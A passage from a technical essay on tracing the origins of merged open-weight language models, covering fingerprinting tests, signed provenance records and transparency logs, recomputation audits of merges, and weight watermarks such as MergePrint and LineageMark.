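ATTNDIFF, the method of Zhang and colleagues, runs each model on 60 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". For each pair, it records how the changed word shifts attention in every part of the network, and keeps the three largest singular values of each shift. It then checks whether two models have the same pattern of similarities among the 60 pairs, which works even if the models differ in size. Related models typically scored above 0.98 and unrelated families below 0.22. Llemma scored 0.986, compared with only 0.51 on an older weight fingerprint.

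Zhang and colleagues also tested a weight merge with three known parents. It scored 0.973, 0.956 and 0.9996 against them, which they take as successful attribution to all three. The result would be more convincing if they had also tested a model from the same family that was not used in the merge. If that model also scored 0.96, the test would have identified only the family, not the parents. They also tested FuseLLM-7B, which imitates the combined outputs of three models with different architectures. It scored 0.996 with Llama-2-7B and about 0.79 with each of the others, where the older fingerprint found almost nothing. So ATTNDIFF can detect a model's influence even when its weights weren't copied, which is useful to an owner but makes a match harder to interpret.

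### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco's free tool, which Help Net Security covered in April 2026, is the most practical of these tests. It can compare a model with another model or with a database of fingerprints from about 150 base models. According to Cisco, it runs on an ordinary processor.

The kit works in two stages. It starts with the configuration files, without loading any weights, and classes two models as related if their architectures match closely enough. Otherwise, it goes on to compare five signals from the weights:

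- *Embedding anchor similarity* looks at the weights that represent each token, and compares the angles between a selected set of tokens.
- *Embedding norm distribution* compares the lengths of those token representations, which reflect how often words occurred in training.
- *Norm layer fingerprint* compares the small layers that rescale values inside the network, because fine-tuning barely changes them.
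- *Layer energy profile* compares how the overall size of the weights rises and falls from layer to layer.
- *Weight-value cosine* compares the weights in a sample of matching layers directly, though the kit's documentation describes it as a comparison of summary statistics for each layer.

The kit combines the five into a score between 0 and 1. It also compares the models' tokenizers but leaves the result out of the verdict, because independently trained models often share a tokenizer.

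Cisco tested its *Model Provenance Kit* on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 not, and the kit got four wrong. All four involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or rebuilding the vocabulary. This is a good result, since some of the pairs were deliberately difficult. But according to the kit's documentation, Cisco used the same 111 pairs to decide how much each signal counts, so the error rate on new models could be higher.

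The configuration stage is harder to defend. Cisco says a configuration file can't establish a model's origin, yet under the documented rules a close structural match gets the verdict "Confirmed Match", regardless of the weights. An independent developer who copied Llama 2's architecture exactly could presumably get that verdict without using any of Meta's weights. Cisco reports that the kit correctly separated OpenLLaMA from Llama 2, so the configuration check must be able to catch at least some such cases.

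The kit has the same limitation as GhostSpec for merges. The kit's benchmark includes LoRA merging, but Cisco gives no result for merges of several models. A scan can only return entries from the database, which holds base models, so a merge of two Qwen fine-tunes would at best be identified as Qwen. This is still useful because a scan can narrow three million models to one family, and an investigator can then run a subtraction test on each member of that family.

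### Tests by query alone

If a company only offers its model through a server, outsiders can examine only its outputs. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) rely on a fine-tuned model's tendency to continue a sentence the way its parent would. They send a model and its suspected parent the same random prompts, avoiding ones with an obvious continuation like "To be or not to", and count how often the next token is the same.

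A raw agreement rate means little because unrelated models also agree some of the time. The test therefore measures how often the suspect agrees with control models that are not its ancestors. It reports a parent only if the suspect agrees with the candidate significantly more often than with every control, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 45% of prompts and with the closest control on 40%. This gap just misses the usual 5% significance level with 500 prompts, but with 3,000 it is nearly four standard errors wide and passes easily.

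Nikolić and colleagues ran this test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the parents it named were correct, and it found 80–90% of the real ones. Using more prompts turned up more true parents but also led to more mistakes, which is unusual for a statistical test. This happened because some unrelated models are somewhat alike, and a larger sample makes that similarity easier to detect too. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four random controls, the share of correct verdicts fell to 55% on a collection of general-purpose models and below 10% on a more varied one.

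The test isn't suited to merges. Given several candidate parents, it identifies at most one, which must beat all the other candidates as well as the controls. An even merge of two candidates might agree with both equally often, in which case neither would beat the other and the test would report no parent.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that returns a set of a suspect model's likely ancestors. The procedure measures how far each candidate's answers are from the suspect's and tests whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. It estimates the effect of chance by repeatedly shuffling the distances among the candidates for each prompt. If the closest candidate stands out, the procedure moves it into the set and tests the remaining candidates again, until none stands out. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues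 prove that, given enough prompts and some standard assumptions, the set contains every true ancestor with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%.

In one experiment, each suspect had two true ancestors among 50 candidates. The procedure returned a set that contained both of them 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average, so it rarely included any other model. But the two ancestors were a parent and a grandparent in a chain of fine-tuned models, so the experiment doesn't test merging, which is one of the reasons Qiu and colleagues give for wanting a set. Their proof that the procedure finds exactly the right set also assumes that every true ancestor is closer to the suspect than every unrelated model. A hidden component with a mixing weight of 0.1 may well violate this assumption, because uninvolved siblings of the main component could give answers more similar to the suspect's.

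### What a match leaves open

A match doesn't establish which model came first. Thakur and Khoury's score is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish a parent from a child without outside information such as release dates. The subtraction test has a similar problem. If R = 0.6N + 0.4Q, then N = (R − 0.4Q)/0.6. The equation shows that the three models lie on one line, and somebody could have made N by starting at Q and going past R. This would be an odd thing to do, and dated uploads will usually rule it out, but the conclusion then depends partly on the dates.

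A match also doesn't show that anyone did anything wrong. Cursor had permission to use Kimi K2.5, and NVIDIA documents that it built some Nemotron models on Qwen. In a study with the model-fingerprinting group VAIL, Cisco tested whether two kinds of fingerprint could detect this known relationship between Nemotron and Qwen. Qwen models made up 12.0% of Cisco's catalogue but 20.9% of the nearest neighbours of the Qwen-based Nemotrons. For VAIL, which compares behaviour instead of weights, the figures were 14.9% and 28.1%. The connection is clear for the group, but most of the nearest neighbours in both catalogues weren't Qwen models, so a neighbour list for any single model would be weak evidence. Cisco adds that shared data, teachers or tokenizers can also make models behave alike, and that its own rules require evidence that one model's weights were derived from another's before anyone makes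 a formal claim.

False matches would mostly hurt developers who did nothing wrong. Nikolić and colleagues give the example of two medical models that answer alike because they learned from similar data. A wrong verdict could lead to a lawsuit, or make a team withdraw a working model and retrain it from another parent. GhostSpec gave Meta's Llama-2-13B and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-14B a similarity of 0.78, although the two have no known common ancestor, so an accusation based on that score alone would probably be false.

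The risk of false matches grows when an owner searches a whole platform. A test might find 90% of true descendants and wrongly flag 1% of other models. If an owner runs it on 100,000 models, 100 of which descend from hers, it would find 90 of them and also flag 999 unrelated models, so more than nine out of ten matches would be false. Thakur and Khoury warn that people could misuse such scores to make unfounded infringement claims. They want anyone who gets a match to check metadata and release records, and have a person review the case, before drawing conclusions about where a model came from.

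## The case for a provenance record shipped with the model

Anyone who merges two models knows which two they used, but an outsider trying to identify them later may need a list of candidates, terabytes of downloads and a way to rule out false matches. Supporters of provenance records therefore want the publisher to list the components inside the released model, in a form that software can read and outsiders can check.

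A list of components shipped with the model would have helped the hospital that unknowingly ran a merge with a 40% share of a withdrawn medical model. The hospital's software could have searched its installed models for the withdrawn one and found it the same day, without fingerprinting.

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that combining models without understanding where their data came from can amplify bad behaviour, and recommends "documentation of merged checkpoints". In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out that open models are often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes in several countries, which makes it harder to work out who is accountable for harm.

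Honest developers also lose track of which models theirs depend on. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) presents ModSleuth, which traces the models used to build other models, including those that only generated or filtered training data. Finding some of these dependencies required combining information from papers, model cards, dataset cards and code, and the models' own developers hadn't known about a few of them.

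### What the record has to contain

A good test of a record is whether a stranger could rebuild the merge from it. Here is one that would pass, with invented names and shortened hashes, for a merge with mixing weights of 0.6 and 0.4:

```yaml
components:
  - repository: clinic-lab/medical-7b
    revision: 4f2a91...
    sha256: 71be03...
    licence: apache-2.0
    weight: 0.6
  - repository: some-user/chat-7b
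    revision: c80d17...
    sha256: e5529a...
    licence: cc-by-nc-4.0
    weight: 0.4
method: linear
calculated_in: float32
stored_as: bfloat16
software: mergekit 0.1.4
seed: none
output_sha256: 9c41d6...
```

A provenance record needs a revision identifier as well as the repository name, because publishers can replace a repository's files without changing its name. On Hugging Face, every change creates a new revision with its own identifier, so the identifier points to one fixed set of files.

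Even a revision can contain the wrong weights. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of how language models develop during training, found an example in Pythia, a family of models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The study's software hashed the weights of every checkpoint and flagged any that matched when they should have differed. It flagged Pythia-2.8B, where the files in a widely copied revision of the "standard" model were identical to those of the "deduped" model at the same training step. Somebody who merged that revision and honestly recorded it as "Pythia-2.8B standard" would have named a component that wasn't in the merge, but including a hash would have let others find the mistake.

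The record should also give each component's licence at the time of the merge, since a publisher may change the terms later. In the example, the second component's licence doesn't allow commercial use, which a company would want to know before building a product on the merge.

The remaining entries describe the calculation. A rerun needs the method and the mixing weights, and also the number format and software version, because two programs can round the same average differently. Methods that delete values at random, such as DARE, also need the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices.

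If a component is itself a merge, it should have its own record, which together with the final model's record describes part of the lineage graph. in-toto and SLSA, the existing frameworks for signed statements about how software was built, both let a statement list several inputs to one step, so they could list a merge's components. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that these frameworks can't represent the lineage graph because they assume that every product has a single parent, but that seems too strong for merges. The frameworks do lack a standard way to record a merge method and its mixing weights.

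Chang and colleagues would expand a model's bill of materials to include major datasets, models that generated synthetic data or served as teachers, and anyone who can still access or update the model once it is in use. A merge uses no training data of its own, so most of these entries would belong in the records of the models being merged.

### Where a record can sit

Several formats already have room for at least part of this record.

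Most open models come as safetensors files. Each file has a header that lists every tensor's name, shape, number format and position, followed by the weights. The header can also include a `__metadata__` field, which holds arbitrary pairs of text labels and values. A merging program could write the whole provenance record there, and the record would stay with the weights even if someone copied only that file. But the format defines no label for the models that were merged, and in many files the field contains only the name of the software framework.

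Records in the header are also easy to lose by accident. *BrainSurgery* (Barmina, Pirchert and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for editing and merging checkpoints that reads the tensors, changes them and writes a new file without preserving custom header metadata. A user could therefore scale one tensor with this tool and delete the record without noticing.

A header can't contain the hash of its own file, because inserting the hash would change the file and therefore the hash. So the publisher has to hash only the weights or keep the record in a separate file. Another difficulty is that publishers usually split large models across many safetensors files, each with its own header. A separate file avoids both problems but is easier to leave behind when someone copies the model.

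GGUF is the usual format for running models on personal computers with llama.cpp and similar programs. Its specification defines metadata keys for recording several parent models. The key `general.base_model.count` gives the number of parents, and further keys give each parent's name, version, organisation and repository address. The specification has no standard keys for the mixing weights or for the hashes of the parents' files.

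On Hugging Face, the top of a model card can contain a `base_model` field that lists one or more repositories. A second field, `base_model_relation`, specifies whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized version or a merge, though the site can often infer this. The site uses these fields to draw a model tree, which links each model to its declared parents and children. This is the most useful of the existing records for a recall, because the publisher of a faulty model can look up every declared descendant. However, the `base_model` field identifies a repository but not a revision, and the tree omits any parent that a model card doesn't declare.

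The program mergekit comes closest to recording the whole recipe. Its user lists the components, method, mixing weights and number format in a configuration file, and mergekit saves a copy next to the merged weights. By default it also writes a model card that names the components. The user can pin each component to a revision but doesn't have to. The configuration file omits the random seed, which is a separate option, and mergekit records no hashes.

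The last two formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, are bills of materials, inventories that companies already use to find which of their products contain faulty software. SPDX added a profile for AI models in version 3.0 (2024). It can record that one model descends from another, along with hashes and licences for both. CycloneDX added a component type for machine-learning models in version 1.5 (2023). Its "pedigree" field lists a component's ancestors, and its "formulation" field describes the steps that produced it. CycloneDX can also identify a Hugging Face model by an address that ends in the exact revision.

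The table shows which parts of a sufficient record have a defined place in each format.

| Format | Components | Exact revision | Merge recipe | Components' hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors header | Free text | Free text | Free text | Free text |
| GGUF keys | Yes | Version field | No | No |
| Hugging Face model card | Yes | No | Only the label "merge" | No |
| mergekit configuration | Yes | Optional | Yes, without the seed | No |
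| SPDX 3.0 | Yes | Yes | Free-form settings | Yes |
| CycloneDX | Yes | Yes | General description of steps | Yes |

A publisher could cover everything today by combining a mergekit configuration with a CycloneDX file. The two bill-of-materials formats have better fields, but a hobbyist is much more likely to produce a mergekit configuration because it requires no extra work.

### How signing works

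Anyone can edit a plain text record. A signature lets a recipient detect such edits and check which key signed the record, though it doesn't show that the record is true.

The publisher starts with a pair of keys. The private key, which the publisher keeps secret, produces signatures, and the public key lets anyone check them. Signing a 14-gigabyte file directly would be clumsy, so the signing program first makes a manifest, a short list of every file in the artifact with its hash:

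$$M = \{(\text{name}_1, H(\text{file}_1)), \dots, (\text{name}_n, H(\text{file}_n))\}$$

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The program then calculates the signature σ from the manifest and the private key:

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}(k_{private}, M)$$

A recipient uses the public key to check that σ is a valid signature of the manifest M, then hashes the downloaded files and compares the hashes with those in M. If somebody has changed one weight, the hash of the file containing it no longer matches. If they also change the manifest to match, the signature check fails, and only someone with the private key can make a new signature that passes under the same public key.

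The record must be one of the files in the manifest. If the publisher signs only the weights, somebody can replace the record and the signature will still pass. If the publisher signs only the record, it needs to contain the hash of the merged weights, or somebody could attach it to another model.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a specification and a free program for signing models in this way. The program signs a whole model directory and saves the signature in a separate file, so existing software can still load the model.

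*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the signature inside the model file. It extends the safetensors format for companies that want to distribute encrypted models. The `__metadata__` field stores the signature along with encryption details and access rules. The signature covers the readable header, so it would also protect a provenance record placed there. For each encrypted tensor, the header contains a tag that exposes any change to the data, but an open model has no encrypted tensors, so it has no tags. To protect the weights as well, a version for open models would have to put a hash of every tensor in the header.

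Small publishers may lose their signing keys or fail to keep them secret. The OpenSSF program supports Sigstore, a free service that avoids long-lived keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one from GitHub or Google, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new public key to that account for about ten minutes. The program signs the manifest and throws the private key away. Sigstore then enters the signature in a public log to show that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.

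The recipient then has to specify which account should have signed the model. A launderer can also log in and sign a model, so a valid signature from an unknown account provides very little assurance.

### How a transparency log works

A publisher could still replace one signed record with another. Suppose a company sells a model in March with a list of two components, then adds a third in June after a complaint. Both lists would have valid signatures, so the company could delete the first and claim it had listed all three components from the start.

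A transparency log makes this harder because entries can be added but not changed or removed. It works by combining hashes in pairs. Take a log with four entries whose hashes are h₁ to h₄. The log's operator calculates

$$a = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \qquad b = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4), \qquad root = H(a \,\|\, b)$$

where ‖ means joining two strings. Changing any entry changes its hash, then the hash above it, and finally the root. To show that the third entry is in the log, the operator only has to supply h₄ and a. The recipient hashes the entry to get h₃, calculates b from h₃ and h₄, calculates the root from a and b, and compares it with the root that the operator has published. The number of extra hashes grows very slowly with the size of the log. Four entries need two, and a billion entries need 30.

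The operator can also prove that the log covered by a newer root includes every entry covered by an older one. This prevents the operator from changing or removing old entries unnoticed, as long as independent monitors save old roots and keep checking. In the example, the company could log a new record in June, but others could still find the March record.

A fingerprint match can't show which of two related models was derived from the other, but a log can help. Each entry shows that somebody had committed to a particular model by a certain date, so the owner of a fine-tune who logs its hash before release can later show that it existed before the suspect model was uploaded.

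*Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes using a log even earlier. Developers would log the hashes of their datasets before training begins, so that they couldn't alter the record afterwards to suit the result. However, the paper's prototype only ties a deployed model to a verified file and doesn't cover how the model was made. For a merge, the equivalent would be to log the component hashes when the merge is run.

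### Auditing a merge of two components

Suppose a company downloads the merge described in the example record, and an auditor wants to know whether the record accounts for it. The publisher has signed the record together with the weights.

1. The auditor checks the signature against the account or public key that should have produced it, and hashes the downloaded files. If everything matches, these are the files the publisher signed.
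2. The auditor downloads the medical model and the chat model at the recorded revisions and hashes them. If a hash differs, the record contains an error or somebody has replaced the component's files.
3. The auditor installs the recorded version of mergekit and merges the two components with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in the recorded number format.
4. The auditor hashes the new weights and compares the result with the published ones.

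In the last step, hashing each tensor is better than hashing the whole file. Two copies of a model can contain identical weights but have different file hashes, because their headers differ or their tensors are divided differently among files.

If the weights match exactly, the merge has no hidden component. The auditor can't see what the publisher did, but this hardly matters, because identical weights in the same architecture are the same model regardless of how the publisher made them. The match doesn't verify the components' own histories, so if the chat model is an undisclosed merge, the auditor has to repeat the process for that model.

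The audit requires little computation. For a 7B model in a 16-bit format, the two components and the merge total 42 gigabytes, and downloading them will probably take longer than the calculation. When Barmina and colleagues used an ordinary processor to halve most of the weights in the 7B version of Qwen2.5, loading, calculating and saving took between 11 and 18 seconds, depending on the software. A merge would take longer because it has to read a second model, but it requires no training.

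They also compared BrainSurgery with mergekit by running the same two merges in each, a weighted average of two models and a sum of two task vectors, on small checkpoints with the dimensions of GPT-2. A third program, independent of both, calculated the expected results. All the outputs matched these to within about one part in a million, which is close enough to rule out any substantial hidden component but doesn't guarantee that the files would have the same hash.

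### Why the same audit fails for a training run

An auditor usually can't check a training run by repeating it. Computers round after almost every operation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. In bfloat16, adding 1/256 to 1 gives 1, because the sum is halfway between 1 and the next number the format can store, 1 + 1/128, and this tie rounds down. Adding another 1/256 still gives 1. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1/128, and the total is 1 + 1/128.

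Graphics processors split large sums among thousands of units, and the order of addition can vary between runs, which slightly changes the result. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so these small differences grow over millions of steps. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that two runs of the same procedure on the same machine give different weights, and that a hash mismatch therefore proves nothing. Even an honest rerun would produce a mismatch. The record written during training is therefore the only authoritative account of how the checkpoint was made.

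A plain merge calculates each weight once from two stored numbers, and no error carries over to the next weight. The same program with the same settings should give the same file every time.

Cesarano and Monperrus suggest separating the deterministic steps in producing a model from training. Others can check the deterministic steps, such as preprocessing, saving and quantization, by hash. For training, somebody has to attest that the developer followed a specified procedure. Cesarano and Monperrus don't mention merging there, and elsewhere they group merged checkpoints with trained ones because nobody can infer the behaviour of either by inspection. But computing a weighted average is a deterministic step, even though inspection doesn't reveal how the merged model will behave.

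### What breaks the audit

Rounding is the most common problem. The third weight in the running example was 0.90 in component A and 1.20 in component B. In bfloat16, these become 0.8984 and 1.2031. If a program calculates 0.6 × 0.8984 + 0.4 × 1.2031 at higher precision and rounds once at the end, it gets 1.0234. If it rounds each product to bfloat16 before adding them, it gets 1.0156. Both programs followed the recipe correctly, but their files have different hashes.

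This can slightly change a model's behaviour. Barmina and colleagues also used the two programs to merge or stack three pairs of real models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and ran standard tests on the results. In 21 of 27 comparisons, the scores were statistically indistinguishable. The average difference was 0.23 percentage points and the largest was 1.36. Rounding is a likely cause, though the programs may also differ in other ways.

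Another experiment halved the weights of four Pythia models and then doubled them. In a 32-bit format, this restored every model exactly. In the 16-bit format FP16, only 354 of the 484 tensors in the 2.8B model came back unchanged, and the model then gave different text for six of 70 prompts. FP16 stores very small numbers with fewer digits, so halving can lose the last digit. The record therefore needs to include the number format used in the calculation as well as that of the saved file.

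If the hashes differ, the auditor has to fall back on examining the residual, where rounding errors can mask a small hidden component.

A missing seed causes larger differences. With another seed, DARE deletes different entries, so the auditor's merge will disagree with the published model at a large share of positions. Some of the check is still possible. Suppose DARE deletes half of the entries and doubles the rest, with mixing weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The third weight of the base model is 1.00, and the components changed it by −0.10 and +0.20. The result must be one of four numbers:

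| | B's change deleted | B's change kept |
|---|---|---|
| A's change deleted | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| A's change kept | 0.88 | 1.04 |

Any other value contradicts the record, apart from rounding differences. The auditor can run this test on every weight and also check that about half of the entries are missing. Without the seed, though, the auditor can't confirm that the publisher chose those entries at random. The same seed may produce different random numbers on a different software version or processor, so the record should also include the software version and processor used.

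Private components are a more fundamental problem. If the auditor has A but not B, the recipe R = 0.6A + 0.4B can't fail, because some B will always satisfy it:

$$B = \frac{R - 0.6A}{0.4}$$

A publisher could hide anything in the merge and describe the remainder as "our private model". Including a hash of that private model, B, in the record at least commits the publisher to one file, which an independent auditor could examine later under a confidentiality agreement.

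The same formula gives publishers a reason not to disclose the recipe. Anyone who has the merge, the public component and the mixing weights can use it to reconstruct the private component, apart from rounding errors. For the first weight in the running example, it gives (0.62 − 0.6 × 0.70)/0.4 = 0.50, the exact value in B. Publishers who want to protect a private component may therefore refuse to provide a full record even if they have nothing to hide about its origin. Cesarano and Monperrus expect disclosure to need a form that reveals as little as possible, and probably pressure from regulators or contracts as well.

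The auditor also can't complete the second step if a public component's owner deletes it or Hugging Face removes it. But anyone who kept a copy can supply it, and the auditor can use the hash to confirm that it is the right file.

If the publisher trained the merged model further, the audit can cover only the steps before that training. The publisher would have to release both the merge as it was before training, which the auditor can check by recomputing it, and a separate statement about the training. Without that checkpoint, the auditor can use only the forensic methods.

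### How close existing tools come

No merging tool appears to attach a full, signed list of components to its output as a stated safeguard against laundering. Several projects include parts of such a system, but they were designed for other purposes.

*Atlas* (2025), a framework for tracking machine-learning models through development, has the most suitable requirements. Every transformation of a model must produce an authenticated record, and a verifier must be able to detect omitted, out-of-order or unauthorised steps. Participants can control who sees their datasets and model components, which would help with private components. But *Atlas* emphasises the threat of tampering after a model's developers have made it, for example by a dishonest hosting platform. A launderer is the developer of the merge and can perform the merge outside the framework.

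BrainSurgery makes the recipe easier to check. Users list the input checkpoints and operations in a plan, which anyone with the inputs can rerun. The plan can include tests, such as whether a tensor has the right shape, and the tool can compare two checkpoints and list the differences. Barmina and colleagues asked AI coding agents to review plans, some with a deliberate defect, along with their results. The agents rejected every defective plan, and their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on defective and correct plans, was 94.2%. Agents reviewing ordinary Python programs did about equally well, so the main benefit is a shorter and more uniform file rather than better detection. Barmina and colleagues say the tool is meant to make editing reproducible and doesn't determine whether a modification is authorised or safe.

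Mergekit would need fairly small changes to produce this record. It already saves most of the recipe and reads every component's weights to merge them, so it could calculate the hashes and look up the revisions at the same time. It could also save its own version and the seed, then pass the finished directory to the OpenSSF program for signing. This would give honest users a sufficient record without extra effort, though a dishonest user could still delete it.

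A buyer could refuse to accept a model without a provenance record. Chang and colleagues suggest that procurement rules could require a bill of materials and combine it with technical checks in proportion to the risk. They note that the EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to supply documentation to companies that build on those models, though they treat when to require a bill of materials as a policy choice.

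Cisco's rules for deciding whether two models are related give records considerable weight. They accept official documentation that names the parent and the mechanism, verification of the checkpoints, or authoritative analysis by a third party. Trusting documentation makes sense when a publisher admits to a parent, since the publisher usually has little to gain from inventing one. But a list of components also implies that there were no others, and the buyer should ask for the recomputation to check that claim.

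## The case for marking or protecting the weights before release

A launderer can delete a provenance record in seconds without changing how the model runs. Some researchers therefore want developers to put evidence of a model's origin into its weights before release, so that copying the model also copies the evidence. Others want developers to release weights that stop working when merged. Both approaches rely on the developer whose model might end up in an undisclosed merge, who has a much stronger reason to act than the person running the merge.

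### A secret prompt that survives merging

*MERGEPRINT* (Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to give a particular answer to a particular prompt. The prompt is about 174 characters of near-gibberish, and the answer is a single word, such as "transformer". If a suspect model gives the same answer to that prompt, it probably contains the marked model. The owner doesn't need the suspect model's weights, so the test also works on a model available only through a server, such as Composer 2.

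It is easy to teach a model an odd answer, but merging tends to dilute it. The developer can't train against the real merge because nobody knows in advance what the other components will be. MergePrint uses the base model as a stand-in for all of them:

$$\tilde\theta = \theta_{base} + \alpha\,(\theta_{owner} - \theta_{base})$$

MergePrint shrinks the owner's task vector to a tenth of its size (α = 0.1) and adjusts the owner's weights until the model with the shrunken vector gives the secret answer. A mark that works at a tenth of its strength should survive in a merge where the owner's model has only a small share, unless the other components interfere with it.

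Before changing any weights, the method searches for a prompt to which a diluted version of the owner's model already tends to give the chosen answer and the base model does not, so little training is needed. Marking the mathematics model WizardMath-7B took about seven minutes on one graphics processor and changed its scores on ten standard tests by an average of 0.15 percentage points.

Yamabe and colleagues then merged the marked WizardMath with Llama-2-7B-chat, another fine-tune of Llama-2-7B. They compared MergePrint with two older methods. Instructional Fingerprinting also trains the model to respond to a secret prompt, but without simulating a merge. TRAP doesn't change the weights and instead searches for a prompt that makes the model output a chosen number. The table shows how often the merged model gave the secret answer when the models were merged by task arithmetic.

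| WizardMath's mixing weight | MergePrint | Instructional Fingerprinting | TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

MergePrint also scored 100% at all five weights with TIES, and with DARE applied before either method. The older marks can disappear while the stolen skill remains. At a mixing weight of 0.5, the merge marked with Instructional Fingerprinting still solved 38% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test, compared with 41% for the original WizardMath. At 0.1, the merge marked with MergePrint solved only 26%, not much more than the 22% that Llama-2-7B-chat solves alone, but it still gave the secret answer every time.

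Detection was less reliable in other merges. With the mark in Llama-2-7B-chat instead, detection at 0.1 fell to 86% under task arithmetic. When the researchers merged seven models in equal shares, the mark survived most merge methods, but TIES erased it once the merge included the Japanese model Swallow-7B.

The worst failure occurred in merges of two fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, the mathematics model Abel-7B-002 and the Japanese model Shisa-7B. With the mark in Abel, task arithmetic gave 75% detection at a mixing weight of 0.1 and 100% from 0.3 upwards. TIES gave 100% at 0.1 and 0% from 0.3 upwards, the opposite of what dilution would cause. Yamabe and colleagues say these merges had lost Abel's mathematical ability, so nobody would want them. This is convincing at 0.5 and above, where the mathematics score was 6% or less, but at 0.3 the score was still 20% and the model did well in Japanese.

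A secret prompt is good evidence only if the owner chose it before the dispute. TRAP finds prompts that make an unmodified model give a chosen answer, so someone could use it during a dispute to claim a model they had nothing to do with. An owner could show that the prompt was chosen earlier by entering a hash of the prompt and answer in a transparency log before release. Yamabe and colleagues call their verification procedure "somewhat naïve" and say that its use in ownership claims needs further discussion and agreed policies.

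### Separate marks for each contributor

A model that several contributors modify in turn may need several marks. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) lets each contributor add a mark with a private key and check it later. The check requires the suspect model's weights, but not the original model or anyone else's key.

The key selects groups of weights and gives each weight a plus or a minus sign. Adding up a group with those signs gives a number z, and the mark stores one bit in the sign of z:

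$$z = \sum_i \phi_i\,w_i, \qquad \phi_i \in \{-1, +1\}$$

For example, suppose three weights of 0.20, −0.10 and 0.40 are assigned the signs +, − and −. Multiplying each weight by its sign and adding the results gives 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.10, which reads as a 0. To store a 1 instead, the program moves each weight by 0.05 in the direction of its sign, giving 0.25, −0.15 and 0.35. The sum is now 0.05, which reads as a 1. Real groups are much larger, so each weight has to move very little.

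A mark has 32 bits. The program stores several copies of each bit in different parts of the model and reads the bit by majority vote among the copies, with larger sums counting for more. It edits only weights expected to remain stable under later changes. Each contributor's key selects different groups of weights, so a new mark disturbs the old ones only slightly.

The experiments used three small models from the OPT family, with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The original developer marked each model, then three more contributors in turn fine-tuned all of its weights on medical, legal or mathematical text and added their own marks. All four marks were still fully readable at the end. In a separate test with 12 contributors, all 12 marks were also fully readable.

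Zhang, Xu and Zhu also ran the chain on the smallest model with two older methods. By the end, EmMark's earlier marks matched only 38–66% of their bits, when guessing would match about half. ELLMark's earlier marks seem to have held up much better, at 84–94%, but wrong keys also matched 77% of its bits on average. When a claim needed 75% of bits to match, 176 of 200 false claims passed under ELLMark and one passed under LineageMark. About one would be expected by chance, because a random guess gets at least 24 of 32 bits right roughly once in 286 tries. A stricter threshold would be wise if many people might claim a contribution to the same model.

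The evidence that these marks are harmless is weaker. The smallest model's average score on three general tests fell only from 47.5% to 47.3% over the whole chain, but the model had little ability to lose, since it started at 50.4% on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%.

None of the LineageMark experiments involved a merge, but the effect of one can be estimated. When models are merged by weighted average, the merged model's sum for each bit is the weighted average of their sums. In the example, the sum was −0.10 before marking and 0.05 after it. If the marked model has a mixing weight of 0.6 and the other component's sum is still −0.10, the merged sum is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × (−0.10) = −0.01, and the bit is lost. Other bits would survive because their sums already had the right sign in the unmarked model. As the marked model's share shrinks, the match should therefore fall towards 50%. If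 all the components descend from the marked model, however, most of their sums should have the right sign, and averaging will preserve it. LineageMark would probably be better at showing that a merge came from a marked base than at finding one marked fine-tune among several unmarked ones.

### How marks fade and what they miss

Merging can weaken or remove a mark, but so can other changes to a model. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which merging made watermarks ineffective, and the comparisons above suggest the same for older methods. Fine-tuning on 52,000 general instructions reduced detection of Instructional Fingerprinting to 34% and TRAP to zero, while MergePrint stayed at 100%. Saving the model in an 8-bit format reduced detection of TRAP to 79% and left the other two intact. Deleting the smallest 60% of the weights erased all three marks.

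LineageMark survived 8-bit quantization completely, but at 4 bits each mark lost a few bits. Fine-tuning at 20 times the main experiments' learning rate reduced the match to 91%, and much higher rates reduced it to 78%. Distillation is even more damaging to a mark that depends on a secret prompt, because the student model probably never sees the prompt. Yamabe and colleagues leave that case to future work.

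These tests mostly measure what happens when people modify a model for ordinary reasons. A September 2025 study found that an adversary who knew how the fingerprinting schemes worked could defeat most of the ones tested. A high detection rate after an ordinary merge is therefore good evidence that a scheme can catch careless reuse, but much weaker evidence that it can catch a determined launderer.

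A mark also identifies only models whose makers inserted one, so investigators who find no mark in a merge learn very little about its components. Developers can mark their next release but not the copies people have already downloaded, which investigators have to identify by naturally occurring fingerprints. Someone who uploads a model with its refusals removed has little reason to add a mark that would help platforms block it. If the original developer had marked the model, every descendant might carry the same mark, whether or not it still refuses dangerous requests.

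### Weights that stop working in a merge

Li and colleagues object that marks help only after someone has misused the model and the owner has noticed. They and two other groups instead try to make the merge fail. Each method has to keep the model working on its own while preventing its weights from being successfully averaged with those of other models.

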